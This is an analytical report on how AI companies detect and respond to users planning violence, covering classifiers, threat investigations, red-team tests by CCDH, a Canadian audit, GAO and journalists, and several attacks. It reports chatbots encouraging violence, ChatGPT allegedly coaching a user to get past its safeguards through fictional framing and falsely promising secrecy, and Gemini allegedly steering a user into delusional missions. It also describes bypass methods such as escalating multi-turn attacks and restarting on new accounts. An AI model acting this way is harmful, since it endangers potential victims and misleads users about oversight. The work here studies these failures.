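Clio can still improve the detectors that look for users planning violence. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's existing classifiers flagged it. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but differed on some groups. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures as harmful. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored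 novels with extreme sexual and violent content, which Tamkin and colleagues counted as a possible failure to catch violations. A company could use the same comparison to check whether its violence detector is flagging crime writers or women asking about a dangerous former husband. The comparison relies on the ratings being right, however, and they came from another language model reading the same text.

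Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes overstate harm. One reason is the prompt, which tells the model that groups clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Another is that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. Anthropic advises researchers to let the model give an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select conversations with a separate classifier first.

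That advice matters more for police referrals than for social research. If a model is asked how a user's messages show violent intent, it will probably produce an answer whether the user is a novelist or a killer. It would be better to first ask whether the messages show any violent intent. Other research has focused on the privacy of such tools. *Urania* (2025) offers formal privacy guarantees, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private details could leak.

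### Investigations led by people

Companies also employ threat-intelligence investigators, who study particular groups of attackers or fraudsters and how they work. An investigator can follow a lead from the chat logs to a website, a social media profile or another company. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes several such cases.

In one case, a small set of accounts was used to ask ChatGPT for the locations of US federal offices, a ranking of states by concentration of federal agencies, and information about specific Americans, including presenters at the broadcaster Voice of America. One account was used to ask for help installing software that swaps faces on live video. On their own, the questions about buildings and named people could look like reconnaissance for an attack.

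The users also drafted emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations with a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The firm was supposedly based in Hong Kong, but the users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, were active mostly during mainland business hours, and connected through VPNs. Investigators examined the firm's archived website and LinkedIn profiles as well. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably came from China and that the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's attempts to recruit sources, and it banned the accounts.

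In this case, the wider pattern raised suspicion and also changed the meaning of the questions. A system that only added up warning signs might have treated the federal buildings, the named people and the face-swapping software as steps towards violence. An investigator who read the emails could see a more likely explanation. But OpenAI still could not establish whether the users had sent any of the emails or whether anyone had replied.

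Leads can also come from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating a Russian propaganda account after a tip from Meta, and found that the user had also experimented with Google's Gemini. A person planning an attack could spread his questions over several chatbots in the same way, so that each company would see only some of them. Sharing leads would help, but only if one company first noticed something suspicious.

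Published investigations deal mostly with organised groups. OpenAI's February cases are scams, influence campaigns and the suspected recruitment attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including surveillance and conventional weapons development, but not planned attacks by individuals. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is or how much its investigators missed.

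Organised groups are also easier to investigate in this way. They need websites, fake employees and many accounts, and finding one of these can lead investigators to the others. Someone who plans alone may leave only his chats and a gun shop receipt, and the company will never see the receipt. Investigators could still check whether he has posted threats elsewhere under his own name, but only for the few accounts that reach them, not for the thousands that software may flag in a week.

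## Tests in which researchers posed as attackers

Outsiders can't see which conversations a company flags, but anyone can open an account, pretend to be planning an attack and record the replies. Campaigners, academics, a journalist and a US government agency did this in 2025 and 2026. They learned much more about when chatbots refuse to help than about whether anyone at the companies noticed them.

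### How often chatbots helped

Working with CNN, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The tests ran from 5 November to 11 December 2025 and used the default free versions, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used two accounts, set in the United States and Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. CCDH and CNN published the results on 11 March 2026.

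The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations of politicians, and bombings of synagogues and political parties. The testers also hinted at a motive, such as by making racist or antisemitic remarks. In *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*, Hart describes conversations in which the supposed teenager first showed signs of distress, then moved on to past attacks, and then asked about targets and weapons. The last questions might have looked ordinary on their own, but the earlier messages gave the chatbot ample reason to refuse.

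Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, with Perplexity at 100% and Meta AI at 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude refused in 68% of responses and discouraged the user in 76%, so it must have argued against violence in some replies that CCDH did not count as refusals. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, and DeepSeek ended one exchange about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" According to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), a summary of CNN's report, only Claude connected the warning signs across a conversation.

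Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* found the results eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour. That seems fair, since each chatbot gave about 70 of the little over 700 responses. If those responses were independent, the margin of error on Claude's 68% would be about 11 percentage points either way, but the true margins are wider because several responses came from each scenario. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two replies. Still, chance can't explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

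In a summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH concluded that "the guardrails exist" and that most companies choose not to use them. Claude's results support the first half of that claim, since they show that a popular chatbot can refuse much more often than most did. They don't show how many harmless requests would be blocked by the extra refusals. A chatbot that refused every question about schools would pass the school scenarios, but it would be useless to pupils with ordinary questions about their school. To measure this problem, CCDH would have needed a second set of testers with harmless reasons for asking similar questions.

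Several of the companies said they had made their chatbots safer after the tests. But three in five AI models failed a later test by Tech Against Terrorism, as CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026.

### Separating violence from other harms

A Canadian audit tested fewer products but attacked them much harder. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026 on harms listed in Canada's Bill C-34. A language model played the attacker, opening with a harmless question and escalating over as many as 20 turns, adapting to each reply. A second model checked whether each reply was a refusal and, if not, gave it two scores from 1 to 5, one for how convincing it was and one for how specific. An attempt succeeded if any reply scored at least 4 on both. The method simulates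 a determined user who knows something about getting around safeguards, whereas CCDH's testers behaved more like a teenager who simply asks.

Of 420 attempts, 145 succeeded (35%), but the rates for individual products were very different. The researchers tested three of the companies both through the API and through the consumer app. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| | Through the API | In the consumer app |
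|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | No public API | 3 of 60 (5%) |

The API is the closest outsiders can get to testing the bare model, but it may have filters of its own, and the researchers reached it through a broker called OpenRouter. The two columns are also hard to compare. ChatGPT did better in the app than through the API, but the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. The improvement could come from the app's filters, the different models or both.

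Much of the table does not concern violence against others. The number of attempts in each category implies that three of the ten requests concerned terrorism and one concerned inciting violence. The other six concerned self-harm, hatred, bullying of children, and sexual images made without consent. All four successes against Claude's app involved such images, so none of the 24 attempts on terrorism or incitement succeeded. ChatGPT's app helped in all six attempts about images and four of six about bullying. Without those two categories, the share of attempts that succeeded falls from 38% to 27% for the app and from 62% to 52% for the API, though these figures still include self-harm and hatred.

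The clearest separate result on violence is that the newer of the two Gemini models Steel and colleagues tested through the API helped with terrorism in eight of nine attempts in English. The brief's headline comparison of 2% for Anthropic's model and 62% for Google's therefore doesn't exaggerate how Gemini handled this kind of violence, though nine attempts are very few.

Meta AI's low rate was largely due to a filter that stopped the conversation in 87% of attempts, mostly in response to the harmless opening questions rather than the dangerous requests that followed. The filter prevented harm in the test without recognising violent intent, and it would presumably also block ordinary people who asked the same opening questions. About five months earlier, Meta AI had helped CCDH's testers 97% of the time. Meta may have changed the product in between, or CCDH's opening messages may not have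 triggered the filter.

In the audit, the chatbot suggested a crisis line or similar help in 58% of the attempts about self-harm, but only 12% of those about inciting violence and 10% of those about terrorism. When it did suggest help in the violence and terrorism attempts, it typically reworded advice meant for suicidal people. A person frightened by his own violent thoughts would usually have got an answer or a refusal, without being told whom he could call.

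### Why the same test can give different results

The researchers tested each product on most requests three times in each language. In 27% of these sets of three attempts, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. Results were mixed in half of Gemini's sets and 35% of ChatGPT's, compared with 5% to 10% for Claude's API and Meta AI. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. A real user would also phrase things differently on a second try, so one refusal is weak evidence that a chatbot will refuse again.

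That makes it hard to interpret a test that Mother Jones ran on 14 April 2026 and published in May. A reporter who had studied mass shootings for 14 years opened a free ChatGPT account and asked, in voice mode, for help training with a rifle. ChatGPT became and stayed cautious after the reporter mentioned shooting somewhere other than a range. The reporter then set up a second account in about 60 seconds and started again with harmless questions. This time ChatGPT gave plenty of praise and extensive advice on weapons and tactics, even as the reporter cited past killers and talked about "the day of the shooting". The reporter never said outright that they intended to kill anyone.

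Later in the roughly 20-minute conversation, ChatGPT refused to discuss one type of attack. It answered when the reporter truthfully said they were a journalist doing research, which a real attacker could also claim. It then went back to refusing.

The reporter's attempt shows that a user who met a refusal could get substantial help from ChatGPT a few minutes later. The second account may have worked because ChatGPT had no record of the first conversation, which would be a worrying sign for attempts to keep banned users out. But the Canadian results suggest that ChatGPT might also have helped on the first account if the reporter had started a new chat there. One person's attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

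An anonymous threat assessment expert who read the whole exchange told Mother Jones it was "very disturbing". The chatbot's advice troubled him, and so did its lack of concern. He said young attackers are often ambivalent about killing, and someone needs to ask them what is wrong and encourage them to tell an adult. Refusal rates barely measure whether a chatbot does this. A chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would look safe in most of these tests without addressing the user's ambivalence.

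OpenAI said in a statement to Mother Jones that it has "a zero-tolerance policy" for the use of its tools in violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. It declined an interview and did not answer detailed questions about the test. Mother Jones is not a neutral party, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, a claim OpenAI disputes. However, the magazine published long extracts that readers can judge for themselves.

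Companies also replace models so often that results quickly go out of date, and a new model isn't always safer. Google released a new Gemini model during the Canadian audit, and the researchers repeated their API tests on it. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successes on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on terrorism in English rose from 4 of 9 to 8 of 9. With so few attempts, the rise could be due to chance. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT, announcing its safety summaries a month after the Mother Jones test. The Canadian audit provides little evidence about them because it used new accounts with no earlier conversations to summarise.

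### Whether anyone noticed the testers

All these rates describe what chatbots said. A tester who wants to know about monitoring has to find out what happened to the account.

On 28 April and again on 4 May, the Mother Jones reporter asked OpenAI whether its automated system had flagged the account and, if so, what happened next. OpenAI declined to answer. The conversation itself is poor evidence either way, since 20 minutes may be too short for a person to open a flag, let alone make a decision.

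In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators obtained two plans for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the prompts triggered safeguards in every case, "such as denial, removal of information, or suspending accounts", but that investigators got around them with common techniques. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Another chatbot deleted parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake.

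The locked account is the best evidence in any of these tests that monitoring can catch a simulated attacker. The lock came after the chatbot had given the plan, but it could still matter if an employee then read the conversation and considered calling the police. The lock alone doesn't show whether anyone did. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned the four chatbots to the bombing and grid scenarios and labelled the results A to D, so outsiders can't tell which company locked the account.

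SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Payment details make users easier to identify, but they don't obviously make them less likely to attack anyone. If the moderation rules differ, results from paid accounts may be a poor guide to free ones, and vice versa.

If nothing happens to a tester's account, the software may have missed the conversation, or the flag may still be waiting in a queue. A reviewer may also have decided to keep watching the account, or correctly recognised the conversation as a test. If a reviewer dismisses an invented threat for good reasons, the process has worked, but the researcher can't distinguish this from a failure.

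Company rules also make independent tests harder. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses media and technology for children, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and that Meta's terms forbid users from overriding its filters. If a company closes a tester's account, it may therefore have done so because the tester broke these rules, not because it suspected the tester of planning violence.

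### Pretended intent and public information

The testers wrote as they imagined attackers would. CCDH's testers, posing as teenagers, hinted at a motive and then asked about targets in the same conversation. Some real planners are that open, but others ask two careful questions and leave. A chatbot that does well with open planners could still miss the careful ones.

Testers' accounts can also look more suspicious than real ones. If CCDH divided its 18 scenarios evenly between two accounts on each service, each account planned about nine unrelated attacks within five weeks. That should have been far easier to detect than one person with one grievance, if the software examined the whole account. But a reviewer who looked for the user elsewhere would find none of the evidence that could help show whether a real user is dangerous, such as a job, former colleagues or threats on social media.

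The Elevate benchmark, from the Christchurch Call Foundation, is closer to the case of the invented man who writes about his former colleagues. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the foundation tested whether 11 chatbots could push a user towards violence in conversations that begin with a grievance. Such a test can detect a chatbot that agrees with a user's resentment for days without giving him tactical help.

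The companies' main objection to GAO's findings was that the plans may have added little to what was already public. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. The companies replied that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. They are right that a control group would help. GAO could have given the same task to people with only a search engine and compared how long they took and how good their plans were.

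GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews and judged them viable, though it also found mistakes. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models.

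The argument that the information is already public is weaker when applied to encouragement. A teenager can find a map of a school elsewhere, but a search engine won't praise his plan. Character.AI's seven replies and ChatGPT's praise for the reporter would be dangerous even if they contained no new facts. Whether the information is public matters even less for monitoring, because a question that anyone could answer from a map can still be good evidence of what a user intends to do.

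### What a test of the whole process would record

A fair test would follow researchers posing as people planning violence from their first message to the company's final decision. The company would have to cooperate, because outsiders can't see its flags or reviewers' notes. A few executives could agree to the test without telling the reviewers, and an independent organisation could create the accounts and keep a list of them.

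| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reply | Whether the chatbot helped, refused, encouraged violence or tried to dissuade the user |
| Flag | Whether software flagged the account, and after which message |
| Review | How long the flag waited, what the reviewer read and what they concluded |
| Response | Whether the company did nothing, issued a warning, closed the account or decided to call the police, and how long it took |
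| Return | Whether the company recognised the same person on a second account |

The independent organisation would have to intercept any referral before it reached the police, so that officers didn't waste time on an invented threat or turn up at a tester's door. Some accounts should have months of ordinary use behind them, since a new account that immediately discusses an attack is unusually easy to notice. The scripts could draw on public chat logs of past attackers, with names and places changed. This would reduce the problem of pretended intent, but it would favour detectors trained on those cases.

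The test also needs harmless users who resemble people planning violence, such as a thriller writer and a woman asking what her violent former husband might do. Without them, a company could score well by banning everyone who mentions a gun. Reviewers should see both kinds of account in the same queue.

With 100 independent simulated planners and a measured recall of 80%, even this test would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Measuring the false positive rate would require far more accounts. If a company flagged none of 3,000 harmless testers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, no better than the first detector in the earlier example of a billion-user service. The test also could not measure precision in ordinary use, because the organisers would choose the ratio of planners to harmless users. To show precision in ordinary use, the company would have to publish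 what its reviewers conclude about the real accounts in their queue.

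## Attacks whose perpetrators had used chatbots

The Tumbler Ridge shooting has produced more public evidence than any outside test about how OpenAI handles accounts that its software flags. OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the case, and journalists have described the debate inside the company, often relying on unnamed sources. The people suing OpenAI over the shooting allege much more, but no court has yet ruled on whether those allegations are true.

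### The flag, the debate and the ban

Jesse Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Johnson (2026), in *'Barbie with a body count'*, quotes court complaints alleging that she told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack". According to the complaints, ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realised, and she answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but hadn't done so.

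In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged her account. The company said this software looks for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). One of the lawsuits says the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days.

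OpenAI confirms that human reviewers then considered whether to ban her and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed a referral, according to The Decoder, and management decided against it. OpenAI says it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, the company also said it has to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and, as Mother Jones reported in April 2026, the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

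The plaintiffs give a different account of the debate, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). According to a complaint amended in December, the company rejected that recommendation twice (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

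In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs blame the decision on the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. In one complaint, the plaintiffs say that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approved it. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs believe but don't know at first hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. OpenAI has since told the court that Altman wasn't involved.

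In the quoted statement, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. The investigators and management may even have agreed about the facts, since a user can be a credible threat without planning an attack soon, and OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be both credible and imminent. The attack came eight months later, so management was right that it wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, OpenAI applied its standard correctly and still failed to report a dangerous user, so the main fault was in the threshold. OpenAI has since loosened it.

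OpenAI closed the account that month, so the people who had read her conversations could no longer follow what she wrote on it. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk by sending her to another chatbot, though this is a guess about motive.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through another account. OpenAI says it discovered this only after police had named her as the attacker. It hasn't explained how she avoided its system for recognising banned users, or said when she came back. Johnson describes an exchange from six months before the shooting, around August 2025, so Van Rootselaar had probably returned within about two months of the ban.

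OpenAI fought to keep the chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled against the company on 3 December 2026. She allowed the parties to withhold advice about weapons and explosives. Mother Jones had already published two articles about the conversations. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) noted that the first, published in September, did not disclose its sources. The second, published in November, quoted several unnamed people.

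The complaints support part of the magazine's report. Both allege that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. Doing so would have made it harder for a detector that excludes fiction, as many must, to tell her apart from a novelist. But few novelists would ask how to reword a refused request about a mass shooting, and a monitor that read that conversation could have flagged the question as a warning sign.

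CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that, according to the filings, she had played out the school attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT. Dozens of such stories from one person who also asked about real guns are much harder to explain innocently than a single story, which any horror fan might write. A system that kept a record across conversations would have had a good chance of detecting the pattern.

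Some of the replies Johnson quotes are alarming in themselves. After she said that she had access to firearms, ChatGPT allegedly told her, "You’ve bridged fantasy and reality." When she asked about shooting people at West Edmonton Mall, a shopping centre in Alberta, and what would stop her, it allegedly wrote that it was not calling the police. She pointed out that it couldn't, and its next reply included the line, "You could tell me anything and no one would know."

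That was untrue, since OpenAI's software checks conversations and its staff read some of them. A promise of secrecy may lead a user to write more openly, which would make detection easier. But this is a terrible answer to someone who has just asked what would stop her, because it implies that nobody would.

Johnson does not say when the exchange about the mall took place. Van Rootselaar had named a place and a method, and she later wrote that she was going to do it. If the exchange was on her first account, before the ban, reviewers had a stated target to consider, and their finding that there was no credible planning is very hard to defend. If it was on her second account, nobody at OpenAI learned of a fairly explicit threat.

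OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In its motion to dismiss, the company says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help, according to EconoTimes. It also says more than 10,000 messages mention neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. OpenAI doesn't appear to deny that ChatGPT wrote the replies in the complaints, so the dispute is mainly about how typical they were.

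The 1,800 refusals support OpenAI's case that ChatGPT often refused to help, but they also raise the awkward question of whether the company's monitoring took them into account. If the record runs to roughly 10,000 messages and half of them are hers, ChatGPT refused about a third of what she asked, and even if all of them are hers, it refused nearly a fifth. Few ordinary users can have a rate that high, although people who write violent or sexual fiction might. Counting each account's refusals takes very little computing. OpenAI hasn't said how many of hers came after the ban, or whether any of them led its software to flag the second account.

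OpenAI also argues that its safeguards drove her away. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company says she complained about the new version of ChatGPT after a run of replies steering her towards safety, and said she would use other AI tools. Her use then fell by more than 90%. The plaintiffs say an update that autumn had made violent content easier to get. If OpenAI is right, stricter replies reduced ChatGPT's part in her planning but may have led her to do some of it with tools from a company that knew nothing about her.

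She did not stop using ChatGPT completely. The amended complaint says ChatGPT sent its last message to her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about the 10,000 messages, since a user can discuss shooting people at a school without naming the school.

### The attack and what followed

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

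OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days later, according to a CBC report cited by Mother Jones, and later also gave the police the second account. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the June 2025 ban, about ten days after the shooting, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

In April, Altman wrote in a letter to the town's newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). His apology doesn't establish that alerting them would have saved anyone.

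### Whether a referral could have prevented it

Police and health services already knew a lot about Van Rootselaar. Mother Jones describes a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital stays. In 2023, officers went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police had once taken guns from the home and returned them, but she used different guns in the attack.

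This history supports opposite conclusions. The pessimistic one is that another report about a troubled teenager would have changed little, because the authorities had already had several chances to intervene. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that police have often failed to respond properly to reports. If OpenAI's account of the logs is right, officers would also have had no named school or victim to protect.

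The argument for a referral is that it could have combined what OpenAI and the police knew. OpenAI had read her violent scenarios but probably didn't know about the hospital stays or the guns. The police knew about those but hadn't seen the chats. A threat assessment team with both sets of information would have had eight months to speak to her family, arrange treatment or check what weapons she could reach.

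A referral would probably have given the town a better chance, though nobody can say how much better. Much of the evidence is in the files of Canadian police, hospitals and schools. OpenAI makes the same point in asking the court to send the lawsuits to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The company benefits from moving attention to other institutions, but it is right that the answers are likely to be there.

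Telling a parent might also have helped. Corley's ruling describes Van Rootselaar as a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI did not yet alert parents to such bans. If it had, her mother might have been able to tell within a day whether the stories matched anything happening at home.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

Matthew Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about explosives and untraceable phones five days before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. OpenAI has not reported flagging his use of ChatGPT before the explosion, and its investigator found the conversation only by searching for his name afterwards. Mother Jones quotes the company's defence that ChatGPT gave information already available on the internet and "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities".

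The defence concerns what ChatGPT told him, not whether anyone should have noticed him. If the replies did contain such warnings, the subject was recognisably dangerous at the time, and software could have used the same signs to send the conversation to a reviewer.

The questions that journalists have published don't mention a hotel or a date, so under the standard OpenAI then used, a reviewer might well have decided that there was no imminent threat. But OpenAI could evidently connect the account with Livelsberger's name, since that is how it found the chats. If a reviewer had opened the flag within a day or two, OpenAI could have told the police his name and his interest in explosives, and they would have had several days to look for him. Even then, I don't think the chance of stopping him was very high.

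### Florida State University, April 2025

Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University. The television station WCTV obtained his ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones's summary of the station's findings, he had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when a campus building would be busiest. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun, and it told him.

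No review process could have acted on the last question in time. The only protection at that point was a refusal, and ChatGPT didn't refuse. The earlier messages gave OpenAI more time to act, but students ask about busy times for many reasons, and a criminology student might ask about trials. These questions become worrying when read together with the suicidal thoughts, so a detector that judged each question separately would probably have missed him.

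OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack and passed the information to the police. It has not said whether its software had flagged anything earlier. In a Florida lawsuit, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Perhaps no employee knew, but it is still an open question whether the software should have shown someone the conversations. A reviewer who read the suicidal messages might have directed the gunman to a crisis line instead of contacting the police. A few months later, OpenAI described this as its policy for self-harm, with no exception for users who also ask about school shooters.

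### Pirkkala, May 2025

A teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to a CNN report on court documents, cited by Mother Jones. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about mass killings, methods of attack and hiding evidence.

In the Pirkkala case, OpenAI had more time than in Las Vegas and a longer series of messages to judge. Many teenagers are curious about mass killers, but a boy who keeps asking about them for months and also asks how to hide evidence is a much stronger candidate for review. OpenAI could have told his school, his parents and the police while he was still preparing. Pirkkala is the clearest missed opportunity among the shorter cases, if his conversations looked as bad at the time as they do in a list made by investigators.

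OpenAI hasn't commented publicly on the case and didn't answer Mother Jones' questions about it, so it's unclear whether the company missed him or saw him and did nothing. If OpenAI missed him, it would need better detection software, but that software would have made no difference if a flag went unread or a reviewer dismissed it.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Unlike the users in the other cases, Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who used Google's Gemini, did not attack anyone. A wrongful death lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Gemini exploited his emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. During one mission, the suit alleges, he was armed near Miami International Airport and close to carrying out a mass killing. It also alleges that Gemini later encouraged his suicide. Google said in response to his death that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that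 AI models are not perfect, according to Mother Jones.

If the allegations are true, much of the danger was in Gemini's messages. A detector that reads only what users write is designed to catch someone asking for help with a plan, but Gavalas may have been following a plan that Gemini gave him. To catch this, Google would have needed to check Gemini's replies too, and to treat a long delusional story as a possible danger to other people.

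ChatGPT allegedly played a similar part in Connecticut in August 2025, when a man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. According to a lawsuit, the chatbot affirmed his belief that she had tried to poison him. A man with that belief might never ask about weapons or opening hours, so a detector for violent planning could easily miss him.

The litigation over Gavalas may establish what Google's systems recorded. This would suggest a problem with review or the threshold for intervening if the systems raised flags that nobody acted on, or with detection if they raised none. Either way, an early response would have had a fair chance of helping, because he went to the airport before his death and the trip ended without an attack. A crisis team might have been better than armed police for a deluded man carrying weapons, though officers would probably have had to go with them.

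### Where each process failed

The table treats Van Rootselaar's two accounts separately, because OpenAI handled them in completely different ways.

| Case | Flag beforehand | Human review beforehand | Company's action beforehand | Where the process failed | Could a referral have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Yes, in June 2025 | Yes; about a dozen staff reportedly discussed it | Ban, no referral | Threshold | Possibly; police had eight months and already knew her |
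| Tumbler Ridge, second account | None disclosed | No; OpenAI found the account after the attack | Refusals and advice to seek help | Ban evasion, and probably detection | Possibly, with a stronger case than in June |
| Las Vegas | None disclosed | Apparently not | Warnings in the replies, according to OpenAI | Probably detection | Only if review took a day or two |
| Florida State | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed | Probably detection | Perhaps, from the earlier messages; not from the last question |
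| Pirkkala | Not known | Not known | Not known | Detection or review | Quite possibly; he prepared for nearly four months |
| Gavalas | Not established | Not established | Not established | Detection, review or threshold | Quite possibly, with a mental health response |

The entries for detection are partly inferred from what OpenAI has not disclosed. The company has had strong reasons to publicise a case in which its software flagged an attacker early, but few reasons to announce that nobody read a flag. Some of the cases marked "None disclosed" may therefore be ones in which the software flagged the attacker but nobody reviewed the flag.

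None of the rows lists a failure in police response, because no company is known to have told the police about any of these people beforehand. The Canadian authorities may have handled Van Rootselaar badly in earlier years, but nobody gave them the chats to act on. These cases can't show how well officers deal with a warning from an AI company, and the argument for referrals depends on how well they do.

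Only the first Tumbler Ridge account provides evidence about OpenAI's referral threshold. A looser threshold would probably have led OpenAI to refer it, and OpenAI says its current criteria would have. A looser threshold would not have helped with a conversation that no employee had opened. In this small set of cases, finding the users looks like the more common problem, but the public argument since February has concentrated on the threshold.

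### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's messages now knows about the attack that followed. Lawyers have picked out the most alarming of thousands of messages and presented them together. The reviewers in June 2025 saw only the first account and had other accounts to review. OpenAI's totals of refusals and advice to seek help are also selective, but for the opposite purpose. Judging the reviewers fairly would require reading the first account's messages in their original order, up to the day of the ban.

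Threat assessors also worry about organisations failing to report real threats. One who works in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations write down a concern and then "talk themselves out of it" because they fear making a wrongful report. Hindsight doesn't excuse this, because if about a dozen employees thought the account worth debating, at least some people could see the danger before the attack.

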